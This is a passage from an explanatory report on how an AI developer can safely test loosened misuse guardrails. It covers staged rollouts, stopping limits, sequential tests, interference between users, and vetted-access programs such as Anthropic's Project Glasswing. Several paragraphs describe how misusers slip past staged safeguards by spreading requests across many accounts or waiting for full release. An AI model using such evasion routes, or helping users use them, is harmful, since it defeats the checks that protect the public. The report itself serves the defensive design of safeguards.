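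| 1 in 500 | 60 | 3 | 58% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 1.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.05% |

The stage therefore reliably distinguishes a harm rate of 1 in 200 from one of 1 in 10,000, but it often misses rates in between. A later stage with 20% of users would let 6,000 band requests through, and a limit of five harms there would catch a rate of 1 in 500 about 99% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic if a few people cause most of the harm. Suppose again that 15 people would cause ten harms each. There is a 46% chance that the 5% includes none of them, so the chance of stopping falls from 98% to 54%.

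Passing the stage doesn't show that full release is safe. Suppose the developer would tolerate 30 added harms a month, a rate of 1 in 1,000. Even if the stage produces no harm, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate at 1 in 500, or 60 a month. That result may justify a larger stage but not full release. In the 20% stage, the developer could see one harm and still conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 1,000.

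Companies that run online experiments often set such tolerances. Kim, Byun and Jang (2026) study how to keep within them in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*. They use "guardrail" to mean a limit on how much a change may worsen a business metric for a particular group, not a filter on requests. In their simulation, a ride-hailing company chooses where in New York to pay drivers extra without taking too many trips away from the areas where riders wait longest.

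When the company trusted its best estimates, 16% of the plans it chose broke the limit. Under the method Kim and colleagues propose, the company adopts a plan only if a pessimistic bound on its effect also stays within the limit. This reduced the share of chosen plans that broke the limit to 0.06%, but the company kept its existing arrangement in about a quarter of the simulations. A developer who applies the same principle to a guardrail will sometimes reject a harmless change because there is too little evidence that it is safe.

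The developer may also want to track several harms, such as fraud, harassment and account theft. Kim and colleagues cite a finding that testing a single change on several measures doesn't require a stricter significance level if the change must pass on every one. Under that requirement, good results on fraud can't make up for an increase in account theft.

### Waiting for the results

A rollout with a limit of three harms can cause more than three, because harms can take weeks to come to light. At a true rate of 1 in 200, the 5% stage causes a harm every four days on average, so the third occurs around day 12. If each harm takes 60 days to come to light, as disputes over card payments can at Stripe, the developer learns of the third around day 72. If the new rule stays in force until then, it will have caused about 18 harms.

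The developer can limit this by returning the 5% to the old rule after 30 days and waiting another 60 before deciding. The average falls to 7.5 harms, but each stage takes three months, so stages at 5%, 20% and 50% would take nine months in all. Honest users would also lose the looser rule for two months at a time, and people who might adapt to it would have little time to do so. A reasonable compromise is to interrupt only the first stage, when the danger is least certain.

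### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

Most developers look at the results before a stage ends. This is harmless unless they act whenever the numbers happen to look good or bad.

Suppose the developer plans to expand as soon as 600 band requests in a row lead to no harm. If the true rate is 1 harm in 200 requests, any particular batch of 600 has only a 5% chance of being harmless. But if the developer restarts the count after each harm, the chance of getting at least one harmless run of 600 is about 27% in a month of 1,500 requests and about 70% in three months. A rule that adds 150 harms a month would probably pass if the developer kept waiting.

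Checking the results every week can also lead a developer to reject an acceptable rule. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the 5% stage has about a 5% chance of two or more harms in any one week. A developer who stops the rollout at the first such week has a 20% chance of stopping within four weeks and a 49% chance within twelve.

The limit of three harms avoids this because it applies to the whole stage. The total can only rise, so the chance of reaching three is the same whether the developer checks every hour or once at the end. A sequential test is more suitable when a stage has no fixed length or the developer wants to be able to expand early, because its error rate accounts for repeated checks.

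The statistician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version in the 1940s. It compares two possible rates by keeping a running score, the likelihood ratio. For rates of 1 in 200 and 1 in 10,000, the score after *n* requests and *k* harms is:

score = 50^*k* × 0.9951^(*n* − *k*)

The score starts at 1. Each harm multiplies it by 50, because a harm is 50 times as likely at the higher rate (1 in 200) as at the lower rate (1 in 10,000). Each harmless request multiplies it by 0.9951, because harmless requests are slightly less likely at the higher rate. The developer stops the rollout if the score reaches 20 and accepts the lower rate if it falls to 1/20. If the lower rate is the true one, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the developer checks the score. If the higher rate is the true one, the chance that the score ever falls to 1/20 is also at most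 1 in 20.

With no harms, the score falls to 1/20 after about 610 requests, almost the same as the 600 in the faulty plan. Unlike the faulty plan, this one still counts earlier harms, so the developer needs about 1,410 requests in total to reach the same conclusion after one harm, and about 2,200 after two. One harm among the first 187 requests would stop the rollout at once.

The result depends on which two rates the developer compares. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a test of 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 200 will more often than not favor the lower rate, because the higher one fits the results even worse. The lower rate should therefore be the highest one the developer would accept. Testing 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 200 takes about 750 requests if none leads to harm, and each harm adds about 400 more.

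No test of this kind protects a developer who loosens the rules repeatedly. Kim and colleagues stress that their guarantee covers a single decision, not a series of deployments. If each of ten unsafe proposals has a 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will.

### Why small stages still read low

A well-run small stage can still underestimate the harm at full release, because misusers respond to what is available to most people. Someone who doesn't know which group they are in has a 5% chance of being under the new rule, which is too low to make an attempt worthwhile in the attempt model. Many others won't have heard that anything changed. The stage therefore won't include the 300 harms a month that newcomers would cause at full release.

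Misuse also spreads less when few people can copy it. If every three successes again lead to two more attempts, 150 harms grow to 450 at full release. In a 5% stage, the old rule still blocks 95% of the people who copy a method:

150 / (1 − (2/3) × 0.05) = 155

The developer would scale up the stage's results and forecast 155. Even with half of users under the new rule, the forecast would be only 225.

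Statisticians call this interference, meaning that what happens to one person depends on which rule applies to other people. It can also make the comparison group misleading. Someone under the new rule may learn a technique and pass it to a person under the old rule, who then commits fraud with help that the old rule allows. That fraud counts against the comparison group, so the difference between the groups shrinks.

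Repeat offenders with several accounts cause a similar problem. A person with 20 accounts has a 64% chance of having at least one in the 5% group. They can get a dangerous answer there and do the rest of the work from their other accounts. If investigators trace a third of the 7.5 harms to accounts in the comparison group, the forecast falls from 150 to about 100. The forecast can also rise if the person sends all their harmful requests through the one account where those requests pass. The developer can reduce both errors by linking accounts that share a payment card, phone number or device and assigning them to the same group.

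Kim and colleagues show that interference can badly mislead an experiment that doesn't allow for it. In their example, the interference occurs because extra pay in one area draws drivers away from others. They used records of about 3.1 million New York trips but invented the effects of the pay, so they knew the right answer. Their method assumes that an area is affected only by its own treatment and that of its direct neighbors. When that was true, their 95% bounds were correct at least 95% of the time. When effects also came from farther away, lasted into the next half hour or depended on how busy the neighbors were, the bounds were correct only 56% to 82% of the time.

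The method did worst when effects followed the routes people travel, which connect distant parts of the city. In that case, more than half of the plans it chose broke the limit. Once the method accounted for these routes, its bounds were reliable again, but they were so wide that it chose no plan in 98% of the simulations.

Longer experiments didn't fix the problem. In some simulations, more data led to more unsafe choices because the bounds narrowed around the wrong figure. A check for unexplained patterns caught many of the errors but almost completely missed the influence of busy neighbors. A guardrail's developer would have even more trouble choosing the right connections to include, because misusers don't disclose their contacts.

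### Longer stages, whole regions and a group held back

Longer stages give people time to notice the new rule. A small stage won't show the full adjustment however long it lasts, but a rate that climbs from month to month is a warning that people are adapting.

Comparing forecasts across stages can also warn that users are affecting one another. Kim and colleagues cite work on detecting this interference as the treated share of users grows. In the example, the forecast for full release would rise from 155 at 5% of users to 173 at 20% and 225 at 50%. Without interference, the forecast would stay the same apart from random variation. But half of the eventual harm appears only between the 50% stage and full release, so the rising forecast gives only a small warning relative to the danger.

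Giving the new rule to everyone in a region makes the test more like a full release. The developer can announce the change there, and people who share methods locally can all use them. If 90% of the people who copy a method live in the same region, the forecast in the example rises to 375. Kim and colleagues cite an Airbnb pricing experiment in which assigning whole clusters instead of single units reduced the bias from interference.

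Rolling out by region works only if people share methods mostly within their own region. Griffin and colleagues found that suspicious pandemic loans spread along Facebook ties regardless of distance, so a country with its own language may be a better choice than a city. Regional tests also give less precise results, because one active fraud ring can change the figures for a whole region. If just one of 20 similar regions gets the new rule, it has a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest rise in fraud even if the rule has no effect. The developer needs several regions with the new rule and several without it, assigned at random, and records of fraud in each from before the change.

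Even a regional test leaves some uncertainty, so the developer has to keep measuring after full release. It can keep a random 5% of users under the old rule for a year and use that group to estimate how much fraud would have occurred without the change. Misusers will have had a chance to hear about the new rule by then, because most people have it. The developer should also set a new stopping condition. For example, a developer that expects 30 added harms a month might restore the old rule if it counts 45 in any month, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

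By then the developer also has the outcomes missing from the original log. Going back to the old rule would now be a tightening, and the developer can use the new log to see which recorded harms the old rule would have blocked. The log can't show whether people who have since learned new methods would give up, so restoring the old rule may not bring the total back down to 96.

### When nobody can learn from live failures

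A stopping condition takes effect only after something has gone wrong, which is tolerable when the harm is three frauds but not when it is an epidemic. A rule with a catastrophic flaw would also be very likely to pass a staged rollout. Suppose one band request in a million would lead to a catastrophe. Month-long stages at 5%, 20% and 50% of users would cover 22,500 band requests, so there is a 98% chance that no catastrophe occurs and the developer proceeds to full release. The chance of a catastrophe in the following year is then about 30%.

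Those most able to cause such harm are also unlikely to reveal themselves during a test. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. A state can wait for full release and can afford many accounts.

Anthropic instead loosens its guardrails for users it has checked. In cybersecurity, it began in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. It later extended the project to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains that general release would require much stronger safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

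Anthropic's separate Cyber Verification Program reduces the guardrails for security teams that the company has vetted, for work on systems they have permission to protect. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the program as first covering the less capable Opus and Sonnet models, with access to Mythos models to follow. According to Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, security teams can now apply to use that model too.

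Biology has followed a similar course. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reports that the company is working with the US government to give access to Mythos models to life scientists, whose professional work Fable still blocks. The first participants had enrolled by late August 2026, and researchers can now apply through a Life Sciences Verification Program.

These programs also grow in steps, but as in any trial with vetted users, a clean record at one step is weak evidence of how the public would behave. The company has to base each expansion on how well it can check the next group.

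The checks can fail if an employee of a vetted organization misuses the model or a thief gets into the organization's account, so Anthropic also monitors use. By default, Mythos customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. That may be long enough to notice an attack in progress, but it is too short to trace a harm discovered after 60 days. Some participants in the cybersecurity program can keep an arrangement under which Anthropic retains no data. Anthropic is developing monitoring that runs on records in the customer's own systems.

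Another approach is to give people the results of a model's work without direct access to the model. Anthropic argues that the risk is highest when users can steer a model themselves. Its Claude Security product uses Mythos 5 to scan a customer's code, then returns a list of weaknesses with suggested repairs. The lack of direct access prevents many harmful requests, such as asking the model to write an attack, but the list could still help an attacker who gets hold of it.

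Keeping the stricter guardrail for everyone else makes the model less useful to them, by an amount that varies by field. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Anthropic reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards made little difference there. They affect a virologist who isn't in the program much more, because Fable won't do the work at all.

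Without live failures to count, the decision about who gets access depends on expert testing and judgment, which are hard for outsiders to check. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique posted on LessWrong, objects that Anthropic's assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks relies largely on subjective evidence. It also objects that Anthropic disclosed no independent evaluation of these risks, although the company had let outside groups review other risks. The critique recommends giving an outside assessor all the unpublished data behind the decision, answering the assessor's follow-up questions, and letting the assessor publish conclusions.
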